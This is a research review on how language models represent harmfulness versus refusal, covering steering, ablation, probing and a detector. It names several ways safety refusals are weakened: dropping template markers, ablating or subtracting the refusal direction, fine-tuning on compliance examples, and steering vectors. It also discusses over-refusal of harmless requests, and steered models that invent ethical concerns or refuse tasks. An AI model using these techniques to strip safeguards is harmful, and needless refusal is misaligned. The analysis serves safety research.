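Zhao and colleagues got the idea from removing the chat template's closing markers, so that the prompt ended with the last token of the user's text. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that models often form a refusal at the closing markers and not while reading the request.

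Later tokens can't affect a token's activations, so the activations at the end of the request are the same whether the model refuses with the closing markers or complies without them. What these activations encode about the request therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the model refuses.

Refusals may drop without the markers because the model continues the user's text instead of starting its own turn. In this condition, Llama 2 accepted a request for a tutorial on manipulating people, and its reply began "Everybody loves a good magic trick", which could be the opening of a blog post. The markers clearly matter for refusal, but the drop alone can't show that refusal is determined there.

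### Where the mismatched requests fall

To see what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it accepted. They did this at the last token of the request and again at the last token of the template. Any other request, with activation **h** at the same layer and token, then gets a score:

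$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the request lies closer to the group of harmful requests that were refused. The informative cases are requests that were harmless but refused, or harmful but accepted, because their sign should depend on whether the score reflects harmfulness or refusal. The harmless requests that were refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", an investment strategy.

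| Request | Score at the end of the request | Score at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by whether the model refuses at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and every template token after it. In the middle layers, the last token of the request was the only one where accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests both fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models.

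They then averaged the scores over all layers to get one harmfulness score and one refusal score per request. For ordinary requests to Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together. But the refused harmless requests had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many of the accepted harmful requests had positive ones.

The accepted harmful requests are a weak point because Zhao and colleagues found them differently for the two positions. The models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which supplied the refused harmful group. For the position at the end of the template, they therefore added Sorry-Bench, a wider collection that includes some categories models often accept. For the position at the end of the request, they left out the closing markers, which made accepted examples easier to find. The models would have refused some of those requests under the normal template,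 and the requests may lie near the refused harmful group partly because they come from the same collections.

The over-refusals that Maskey and colleagues studied don't fit this pattern. If requests cluster by behaviour at the end of the template, these harmless requests should have been grouped with the refused ones, but they stayed close to the answered ones. The disagreement may come from the prompts. An XSTest question usually looks harmful because of one alarming word, while Maskey and colleagues used tasks such as translation. Either way, this clustering may not hold for every kind of over-refusal.

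### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues computed two difference-in-means vectors from the clusters. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the end of the template.

The two comparisons are similar because the refused requests were mostly the same harmful ones and the accepted requests were harmless. Neither vector comes from balanced groups like those that separated judgment from action in the two-axis example. The separation therefore depends on the judgment and action signals being in different places. Confounded groups can still give a clean vector at each place if the end of the request holds mostly judgment, with harmful requests at (2, 0), and the end of the template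 holds mostly action, with refused requests at (0, 2). If both signals are present at both places, each vector mixes them.

The two directions had a low average cosine, around 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those it accepted averaged −0.14. Unrelated directions in Llama 2 would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the relationship is weak but probably not zero.

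Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them, which complicates the separation. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

This is consistent with a two-part account, in which adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment, and that judgment leads to refusal wherever the connection between the two is strong enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harm signal is sometimes not enough by itself to cause refusal. But the same results would appear if the harmfulness direction contained some of the refusal direction, and contained more of it in Llama 3 than in the other two models.

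The harmfulness direction also varies more with the subject of the request than the refusal direction does. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories of harm, while the same comparison between refusal directions gave 0.89. This fits the interpretation that Joad and colleagues' shared core is the disposition to decline. It also means that "the harmfulness direction" is an average over several similar judgments.

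### The reply inversion task

Since both directions cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They rewrote the request as "User wants to ..." and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The prompt told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this task, judging the request harmful leads to an affirmative answer instead of a refusal.

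Suppose a user asks for a guide to making candles. Without steering, the model should answer "No". If adding a direction makes the model judge the request harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the direction only makes the model more negative or more inclined to decline, the answer should stay "No". The table gives the results on Qwen2.

| Request | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
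|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Moves from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Moves from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

Llama 3 gave consistent results with a reworded question. On both models, directions from the end of the request changed the answer more than directions from neighbouring tokens did.

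This is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction represents a judgment. Adding it to an ordinary request makes the model more likely to begin with something like "I can't", while adding it here makes the model say "Certainly", so its effect can't come from a fixed preference for certain words.

The judgment again depended on the category. When the test requests all concerned hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" every time at the best layer. The direction for adult content was equally effective, but the one for political campaigning changed the answer only 32% of the time. The average over all categories was 52%.

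The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because the direction might merely favour the word "No", which would explain all three of its rows in the table. The strongest support for this explanation is that subtracting the direction from a harmless request for a candle-making guide pushed the answer towards "Certainly". It would be strange if weakening refusal had made the guide seem more dangerous, so a shift from one answer word to the other is a simpler explanation.

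The tilt wouldn't contradict the main claim, since the model's judgment could stay the same, but it would change how the refusal direction should be understood. A model disposed to refuse should decline to answer the question, and "No" is an answer. Replying publicly to this objection, Zhao and colleagues called "refusal direction" a functional description and said that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusal words suited to the context. On that view, the disposition to refuse is a push towards a certain kind of opening, and the model then completes the reply to match.

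The way they applied the two directions makes a shallow effect more likely. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. Adding the refusal direction only to the request's tokens had almost no effect on Qwen2, so they added it to every input token, including the template tokens from which the model produces its first word.

In every version of the question that Zhao and colleagues list, "Certainly" means the request is harmful and "No" means it is harmless. Neutral labels, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would improve the task because a preference for "No" couldn't affect the answer. The harmfulness direction should still change the answer, while the refusal direction should either have no effect or make the model decline to choose.

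*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the harmfulness half of the experiment with mixed success. Adding the direction changed 33% of the answers on Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result failed a stricter comparison, in which every added vector had the same length and some pointed in random directions. This control is needed because a long enough vector can disturb a model's answers whatever it represents. In that comparison, the harmfulness direction changed no answers, though it pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal result therefore has support from a second Qwen model but not from a newer Llama.

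### What survives fine-tuning, and how well a detector can read it

If judgment and refusal are separate, training should be able to change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept harmful requests it had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores for those requests, measured at the end of each request, barely changed. Some adversarial prompts also lower the refusal signal without changing the judgment of harm, while persuasive rewording can change the judgment.

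Another measurement complicates the fine-tuning result. Zhao and colleagues took the average activation at the end of the template for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted, and subtracted the average for accepted harmless requests. Adding the resulting vector to harmless requests still caused refusals, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. So a signal that could cause refusal had also survived. In the two-axis example, this would look more like leaving harmful requests at (2, 2) and raising the threshold for refusal from 1 to 3 than like moving them to (2, 0). The fine-tuning clearly left the judgment intact, but it may have changed how later layers respond to the refusal signal rather than removing it.

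Zhao and colleagues used the surviving judgment to build a detector called Latent Guard. It calculates the average harmfulness score from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and flags a request if the score is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of requests each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

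| Model | Harmless requests it refused | Harmful requests it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 / 84.4 | 93.9 / 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 / 50.0 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

The detector performs impressively for a method that needs no training and almost no extra computation, but the last column gives weaker support for separating judgment from refusal. If Llama 3 and Qwen2 normally judged these requests harmful and accepted them anyway, the detector should have flagged nearly all of them. It missed 41% for Llama 3 and 45% for Qwen2. Either these models often accept harmful requests because they don't judge them harmful, or the score is a poor measure of their judgment. Llama 2 fits the description of a model that recognises harm and complies anyway much better than the other two do. The harmless column supports the separation more evenly, since most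 of the requests that each model wrongly refused were scored as harmless.

The score has limits as a measure. On harmful requests with persuasive rewording, the detector's accuracy ranged from 41.6% on Llama 2 to 75.0% on Qwen2, though Llama Guard did far worse. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught only 34.0% and 31.7% of the unsafe messages, against 47.2% for Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7%, but it flagged most messages, whether safe or unsafe, and cleared only 35.3% of the safe ones.

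Performance was also poor on an OpenAI moderation dataset until Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of the relevant kind to the harmful group. Accuracy for violent content on Qwen2 then rose from 37.2% to 88.3%. The original score apparently measured similarity to one sort of harmful request, mostly direct instructions to do something wrong. The model may well have represented the harm in other texts along directions the score didn't cover.

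### A difference of concept or a difference of position

The two directions come from nearly the same groups of requests and differ most obviously in the token at which Zhao and colleagues read them. A low cosine similarity between the directions would therefore be weak evidence of two concepts, because a model could represent the same information along different directions at different tokens.

Measurements on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, show how much the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions can depend on the token positions where they are read. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.16 between harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal further downstream, which looks like a replication. When both directions were read at the end of the request, and each coordinate was rescaled to equal variance, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson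 points out that this high figure is close to automatic, because the two contrasts overlap. It is therefore not good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are the same thing. The 0.16 is also weak evidence that they are separate, if moving one of the two readings to another token accounts for most of the difference.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from prompts in five model families, and again from the first 32 tokens of the models' replies. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the prompt directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. At layer 12, the prompt and reply directions for harmfulness had a cosine of 0.19, and those for refusal had a cosine of 0.10. By this measure, directions for the same concept at two positions can be as far apart as directions for two different concepts. The comparison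 isn't exact, since the reply directions come from somewhat different contrasts.

The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also varies by layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found it highest around layer 12 and lowest in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. In the closely related Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues got their best steering results at layers 9 and 11, near that peak. If the two models are alike in this respect, some of the 94% refusal rate from the harmfulness direction could come from what it shares with the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues also describe the separation as cleanest in Llama and Gemma and the directions as more entangled in Mistral and Qwen, which seems to conflict with their own low figures for Qwen.

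Other work has found similar geometry in different settings. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports only weak cosines between harmfulness directions and directions for whether an attack succeeded, and finds that directions read from the request stay more separable than those read from the template. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model and compares the harm direction, layer by layer, with the change in activations that accompanies refusal, rather than with a refusal vector from the template. The cosine never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. The harm signal was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing towards the output. Because the two differ in depth as well as direction, their separation is harder to attribute to the choice of token.

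Punctuation may be a more serious problem than position. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request in billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the request's last token alone predicted 97% to 99% of the variation along this direction.

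The likely cause was a difference in punctuation. Of the requests Chang and colleagues used to build the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with only 19% of the harmless ones. A difference-in-means vector captures such incidental differences, and a missing full stop would show up at the last token of the request. They decided the direction was unsuitable as a comparison for refusal.

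The same flaw could produce Zhao's clusters at the end of the request. If harmful requests tend to end in a word and harmless ones in a full stop or question mark, then an accepted harmful request would fall with the harmful group and a refused harmless question with the harmless group, whatever the model judged. The template always ends in the same token, so the effect would be weaker there, and the clusters could mostly reflect whether the model refused. Zhao's models are seven or eight times larger and were given a different mix of prompts, so the effect may be much smaller in them. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average for each final token, the remaining signal agreed reasonably well across most pretraining runs, so the direction contained more than punctuation. But the cluster results still need repeating with requests that all end the same way.

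Punctuation is a poor explanation for reply inversion. If a direction encoded only a missing full stop, we would not expect it to change the answer to a question about harm, or to change that answer most for requests in its own category.

### How refusal does on the four tests

These models' judgment and behaviour sometimes differ, as they must if the two are separate. The stronger evidence comes from refused harmless requests, which have negative harmfulness scores on all three models. For accepted harmful requests, the mismatch is common on Llama 2 but uncertain on the other two models. A better experiment would establish the model's judgment independently of the clusters. It could use the inversion question to ask the model whether each accepted request could cause harm, and keep only the requests for which the answer is yes.

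The evidence partly meets the requirement that each part be readable separately. The scores at the two positions order the mismatched groups in opposite ways, as they should, which is much better evidence than the low cosine. But the punctuation problem affects this result. Reading both parts at the same token would remove the difference in position. Reblitz-Richardson did something close to this, comparing a refusal direction with a direction for approving or disapproving of a moral scenario, both taken just before the reply. The cosines were 0.10 on OLMo 3 7B, 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen result doesn't establish much because it is too close to what unrelated directions would give there. Activations at that token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have cosines above 0.4. The second direction may also be another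 action disposition, since an approving answer is itself an output.

Reply inversion is the main evidence that an intervention can change judgment and refusal separately. Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's answers about harm, while changing the refusal direction only tilted them towards "No". Ablation had mixed results. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo 3, refusals fell from 25% to zero and accuracy on moral judgments hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. So in at least one widely used model, removing the refusal direction also impaired the judgment of harm, if moral judgment is a fair stand-in for judging a request harmful.

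The hardest requirement is that the judgment influence the action. Adding harmfulness made Llama 3 refuse 94% of the time, as it would if the judgment strongly influenced refusal. But *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases along a harm-recognition direction did not make models refuse. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, faded before the output.

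Patching gives a more careful estimate of how much judging a request harmful contributes to refusing it. Reblitz-Richardson paired similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly, and copied activations between the two at the point where the model settles its reply. In OLMo 3, copying only the part along the harm direction reproduced about a third of the full copy's effect on the refusal signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 59%, and using a wider set of moral directions raised it to 85%. These results suggest that a judgment of harm contributes to refusal but is only one of the inputs, and that its share differs between models. The OLMo figure measures an internal signal rather than actual refusals, which are rare in that model. In one test, it refused only about 17% of the most plainly harmful requests.

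Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to strengthen the link between the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that harmful requests would activate both together. The models became harder to manipulate and refused fewer harmless requests. However, the training also included direct training to refuse harmful requests, so the improvement can't all be due to the link between the two directions.

Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof. Their three models date from 2023 and 2024, and they did not study how the layers between the two positions turn one signal into the other. Chua and colleagues have since extended the geometric findings to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but the causal evidence still comes mostly from much smaller models. The decisive experiment, described in the fourth test, would add harmfulness at the end of the request while holding the refusal coordinate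 at its original value at the end of the template.

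## Whether willingness to help lies on the refusal direction

Removing the refusal direction usually makes a chat model answer requests it would otherwise decline, so refusal and willingness to help may be opposite ends of the same direction. If so, moving a model away from refusal should make it help regardless of why it had been unwilling. The most direct test so far uses harmless questions that a model declines only because of an instruction in its prompt.

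### Refusing for safety and refusing on instruction

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* compares two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. In safety refusals, the model declines a harmful request because of its training. In general refusals, the model declines a harmless request, such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion, because the prompt includes an instruction to refuse everything.

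The researchers asked how many directions it takes to control each kind. They count a behaviour as *t*-dimensional if control improves as they add directions up to *t* and hardly improves after that. Adding the directions has to cause refusals, ablating them has to stop refusals, and the replies have to remain coherent. To ablate several directions at once, they stack them as the rows of a matrix *V* and remove the part of the activation that lies in the subspace the rows span:

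$$\mathbf{h}' = (I - P)\,\mathbf{h}, \qquad P = V^{\top}(VV^{\top})^{-1}V$$

With a single row of length 1, this is ordinary directional ablation.

They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of examples for each kind of refusal. For safety refusals, each pair was a harmful and a harmless prompt, as in Arditi and colleagues' work. For general refusals, each pair was the same harmless question, followed once by a refusal and once by a willing reply. They then tested ablation on harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

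One dimension was enough to control safety refusals in both models. More dimensions added little, and in Qwen, ablating three or five began to damage the text. Even five dimensions were not enough to control general refusals. Ablating them didn't stop Llama from refusing, and in Qwen it changed refusals but made many replies incoherent. Ablating the subspace for safety refusals also did little to stop general refusals.

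That last result matters most for helpfulness. The safety direction worked on safety refusals in the same models, so a badly extracted vector can't explain its failure on harmless questions. Removing the refusal direction is therefore not enough to make a model help. A fairly simple explanation is that a model told to decline is following an instruction when it does so. Ablation may remove the push towards declining harmful requests, but it leaves the model's tendency to follow instructions in place.

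The failure of ablating five dimensions is weaker evidence than it seems. In Llama, ablating the general subspace also failed on plain harmful requests, where ablating a single safety direction succeeded. The extraction method therefore missed a direction that worked, and it could have missed one for general refusals too. A likely reason is that the researchers extracted the general subspace from activations at the end of a finished reply. Those activations may reflect that the model has refused but contain little of what caused it to start refusing.

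The experiment also leaves open whether willingness to help lies at the negative end of the refusal direction. Testing this would require subtracting the direction to push the coordinate below zero. The researchers suppressed refusals only with ablation, which sets the coordinate to zero, so they did not test whether subtraction would make a model answer the fission question despite the instruction.

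### Three judgments that could precede helping

For refusal, harmfulness was an obvious judgment to look for. For helpfulness, there are at least three candidates: that the request is permitted, that the model can fulfil it, and that a given answer serves the user's need. One can be true when another is false. A model can't supply the phone number of an invented person, even if the request is permitted. A website in assembly language is possible to write but probably not what the user needs.

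The evidence that models judge whether helping is permitted is mostly the evidence for Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. However, finding nothing harmful in a request only removes a reason to refuse it, and a model might need another reason to help. Permission can also depend on who is giving the instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports a probe that predicts which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B will follow. The probe scored 0.97, 17 points above a baseline that used only surface features of the prompt. The comparison matters because a model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere. But the probe predicts what the model will do, so it may be detecting a decision rather than a judgment about authority.

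Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence on the judgment that a request can be fulfilled, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't provide, and another for the number of a real private person, which it shouldn't provide. The other two prompts are close variants that the model can properly answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the answerable variants from the average on the refused prompts, which gave one direction for missing knowledge and another for safety.

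In six versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between these directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they aligned best. Two unit vectors with cosine *c* each have a component of length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

along the line midway between them, so the shared part here has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This seems to conflict with Itai and colleagues, who found a cosine of only 0.19 between their directions for missing knowledge and harm in Qwen3-4B. But Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where it steered best, while Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest cosine. Son's prompts also share a topic within each set, so the directions could share incidental content, such as the difference between asking about a private person and asking about a public body.

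Son and colleagues found that the shared direction makes words like "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes", "sure" and "certainly" less likely. This is some of the best evidence that refusal has an opposite end, but that end consists of words that open a willing reply, and a reply that opens this way can still be useless.

The two directions differed little until the last layers, where missing knowledge became associated with words about availability, and safety with words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. If so, this is a problem for a two-part account in which a judgment about the request leads to the refusal. But a model also settles its wording in the late layers, so the late difference could come from choosing how to explain the refusal. A probe trained on safety pairs classified 80%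 to 86% of the knowledge examples correctly, while one trained on knowledge pairs classified only 58% to 63% of the safety examples correctly. This asymmetry was present from the early layers, so the model had some information about the grounds well before the last layers.

The experiment can't show whether that early information is a judgment. Son and colleagues kept only the sets where all six models refused and answered as intended, so judgment and action again agreed in every case. They also read activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about the action.

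*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that probes on a model's activations before it starts to answer can partly predict whether the answer will be correct. The signal is harder to read when the model reasons at length. For GPT-OSS 20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 on one benchmark measure, and a small neural network recovered some of the loss, reaching 0.76. These figures don't show that the model uses the signal to decide whether to try.

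The weakest evidence is for a judgment that an answer serves the user. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested whether a linear probe could pick the reply that people preferred from 8,000 pairs. The probe saw the activations of a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes its text through the same layers several times. It picked correctly 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that preference is mainly a comparison between replies. The revision withdrew this, because a linear probe on the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting:

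$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_2$$

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, and uses probes on pretrained models to label preferred answers for further training. If a model has this information before it is trained as an assistant, the information may be general knowledge of what people like in a text. In both cases the probe reads an existing reply, so neither shows that a model judges what would help before it writes.

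### Following instructions and preferring tasks

Instruction-following is the closest thing to an action disposition for helpfulness, and researchers have looked for a direction that controls it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found a direction that predicted whether a reply would comply with its instruction. It carried over to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, where it did about as well as chance. A direction representing a general willingness to follow instructions should have carried over to both. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo and colleagues, 2025) reports that internal states helped somewhat to detect failures but were inadequate in complex cases.

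Later work has located where a model begins carrying out a particular instruction, but it has not found a general disposition to help. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) used patching to replace an instruction's keyword at each layer of Llama models. The replacement often changed the answer up to a certain layer but rarely did beyond it, so the model had apparently begun carrying out the instruction by then. The models in these tests were always going to follow one instruction or another, so the tests did not compare willingness to help with unwillingness.

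Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured something closer to willingness. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let the model choose which task in each pair to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model prefers that task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activations at the end of the task prompt, and called the probe's weights the preference vector.

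On new tasks, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. A probe on the output of a separate text encoder did worse, so the vector captures more than the task's content. In Gemma, adding the vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's raised the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1% to 99% across the range of strengths. The vector had no comparable effect in Qwen, although it predicted Qwen's choices better. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) describes a similar gap between the representations researchers can read from a model's activations and those they can use to change its behaviour.

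The preference vector doesn't behave like the refusal direction in reverse. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma far down the vector on open-ended requests, it refused harmless ones and invented safety concerns. Steering Gemma up the vector weakened its safety refusals, as subtracting the refusal direction would, but steering it far up could also make it refuse tasks it described as beneath it. If the vector ran from refusing to helping, Gemma should have been most compliant at the top end. The evidence for refusals there is a few example replies, so we can't tell how often they happen.

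Gilg and colleagues describe the vector as evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. The utilities alone can't establish this, because they come from choices, and a disposition to do a task would predict the same choices. Other results support the evaluative interpretation. The vector separated true statements from false ones in both models, including when the statement was an answer already written. When Gilg and colleagues subtracted it from one passage of a harmless business request, Gemma raised a non-existent ethical problem in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when they subtracted it from a neutral passage in the same prompt. A general push towards objecting should have worked from either passage.

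Even so, helpfulness depends on a different evaluation. A model could prefer a maths problem to a dull email and still judge both worth doing for the user. The vector's scores also depend on the character the model is playing. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, completed harmful tasks scored higher than completed harmless ones, reversing the usual order. Gilg and colleagues also describe work by Lu, Song and Wang on Qwen 2.5 14B, in which a single "Valence-Assent Axis" controlled judgments of value, sentiment and truth. If finding something good and assenting to it lie on one axis, evaluation and agreement may be harder to separate than judgment and refusal were.

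### Trait vectors that also change refusal

Steering vectors for traits that seem unrelated to safety can also make a model refuse more or less. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the effect correlates with the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. Vectors with a negative cosine, including the sycophancy vector, weakened safety refusals, and vectors with a positive cosine strengthened them. The relationship was stronger in larger models.

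It would be easy to conclude that sycophancy is an excess of willingness to help, lying on the far side of refusal. The geometry doesn't require this. Adding α**v** changes the activation's coordinate along the refusal direction by

$$\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions. With a cosine of −0.2, steering by a vector of length 10 lowers the refusal coordinate by 2. In the worked example with two axes, that would be enough to stop a refusal, even though 96% of the vector's squared length lies elsewhere. A small overlap can therefore produce a large side effect at high strengths, without the two traits having much in common.

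*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports this reading. Its method adjusts a steering vector to preserve the intended effect while penalising any fall in the probability of refusal words on harmful prompts and any rise on harmless ones. This wouldn't work if changing a trait always changed refusal, so the part of a sycophancy vector that weakens refusal may be unnecessary for sycophancy.

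Steering can also reduce help for reasons unrelated to willingness. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 traits and styles. The replies' average relevance to the question was 44 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 80 when they asked for the trait in the prompt instead. A steered model may therefore stop helping because its replies no longer address the question.

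Finding a vector that does increase help wouldn't settle the matter either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many vectors have the same effect on the output. For small changes, a matrix *J* describes how the output responds to the activations. If **n** is any vector that *J* maps to zero, then

$$J(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{n}) = J\mathbf{v}$$

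and adding **n** to a successful steering vector changes nothing that an experimenter can observe. A "willingness" vector could work perfectly and still point mostly along directions that have nothing to do with willingness.

### When helping becomes sycophancy

Experiments on helpfulness also need a way to tell when a willing reply has stopped being helpful. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* offers a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold for a reply to be sycophantic:

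1. The user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. The reply shifts towards it.
3. The shift reduces the reply's epistemic integrity, for example by leaving out a needed correction or overstating the evidence.

Suppose a student who failed an exam is upset and says the marking was unfair. A sympathetic reply may meet the first two conditions without being sycophantic. If the model also agrees, with no evidence, that the marking was unfair, its reply meets all three. This is so even if the marking was in fact unfair, because the model endorsed the claim without examining it. Revising an answer because the user supplied good evidence doesn't count as sycophancy.

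The rule is useful because it separates accommodating the user from whether accommodation is warranted. This resembles the split between action and judgment, but the rule covers replies rather than activations. A model could meet the third condition because it never examined the claim, or because it detected a problem and did not mention it. The evidence that people can apply the rule comes from a pilot with only 48 items. It is also harder to decide whether a reply has lost epistemic integrity than to check whether it contains a refusal.

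### A grid for worth and help

An experiment to separate judgment from action in helpfulness needs the same four groups as the refusal example. All the requests should be harmless and within the model's ability, so that neither harm nor missing knowledge explains the results. "Helped" should mean only that the model attempted the task as asked, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of helpfulness.

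| Model's judgment | Attempts the task | Doesn't attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Worth doing as asked | Explains fission and fusion | Declines the same question on instruction |
| Not worth doing as asked | Builds the website in assembly language | Suggests ordinary web tools |

The judgment has to be the model's own, so the experimenter could ask it in a separate conversation whether doing the task as asked would serve the user's aim. The answers would be "A" and "B", with their meanings swapped half the time, which avoids the problem with "Certainly" and "No" in the reply inversion task. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) has a measure that checks whether an answer is of the kind the instruction called for, even if it is wrong. Using that measure to score help would keep a failed attempt from counting as unwillingness. The three-condition rule could then identify attempts that go along with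 a user's mistaken assumption.

If the instruction to decline appears only in the right-hand column, a direction for action may just reflect the instruction's wording. One solution is to give every prompt a coloured tag and a rule, such as "answer blue requests and decline red ones", and reverse the rule in half of the prompts. Then neither the tag nor the rule predicts the action on its own.

As in the two-axis example, balanced contrasts between the four groups would give a direction for judgment, **v**<sub>J</sub>, and one for action, **v**<sub>A</sub>.

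*ALTSTEER* (2026) is a partial precedent. It builds a refusal vector from harmful prompts that a model refused and others that it accepted. Both sets are labeled harmful, but the model's own judgment of harm may still differ between them.

To test whether willingness lies on the refusal direction, the experimenter would remove the refusal component from **v**<sub>A</sub> and add the remainder to the model's activations. If the model then attempts more of the tasks it had declined, willingness has a part outside that direction. The experimenter should also remove the other known refusal directions, because a model can have several, and compare the result with random vectors of equal length. Subtracting the refusal direction from the activations on the same prompts would test what the ablation tests left out. To test the link from judgment to action, the experimenter would change the activation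 along **v**<sub>J</sub> while holding its coordinate along **v**<sub>A</sub> fixed, and check whether the model's behavior still changes.

A last step would be to apply the directions to models that are unhelpful without being told to be, such as those that refuse harmless questions. Declining when instructed may work differently from declining spontaneously, just as it seems to work differently from refusing for safety.

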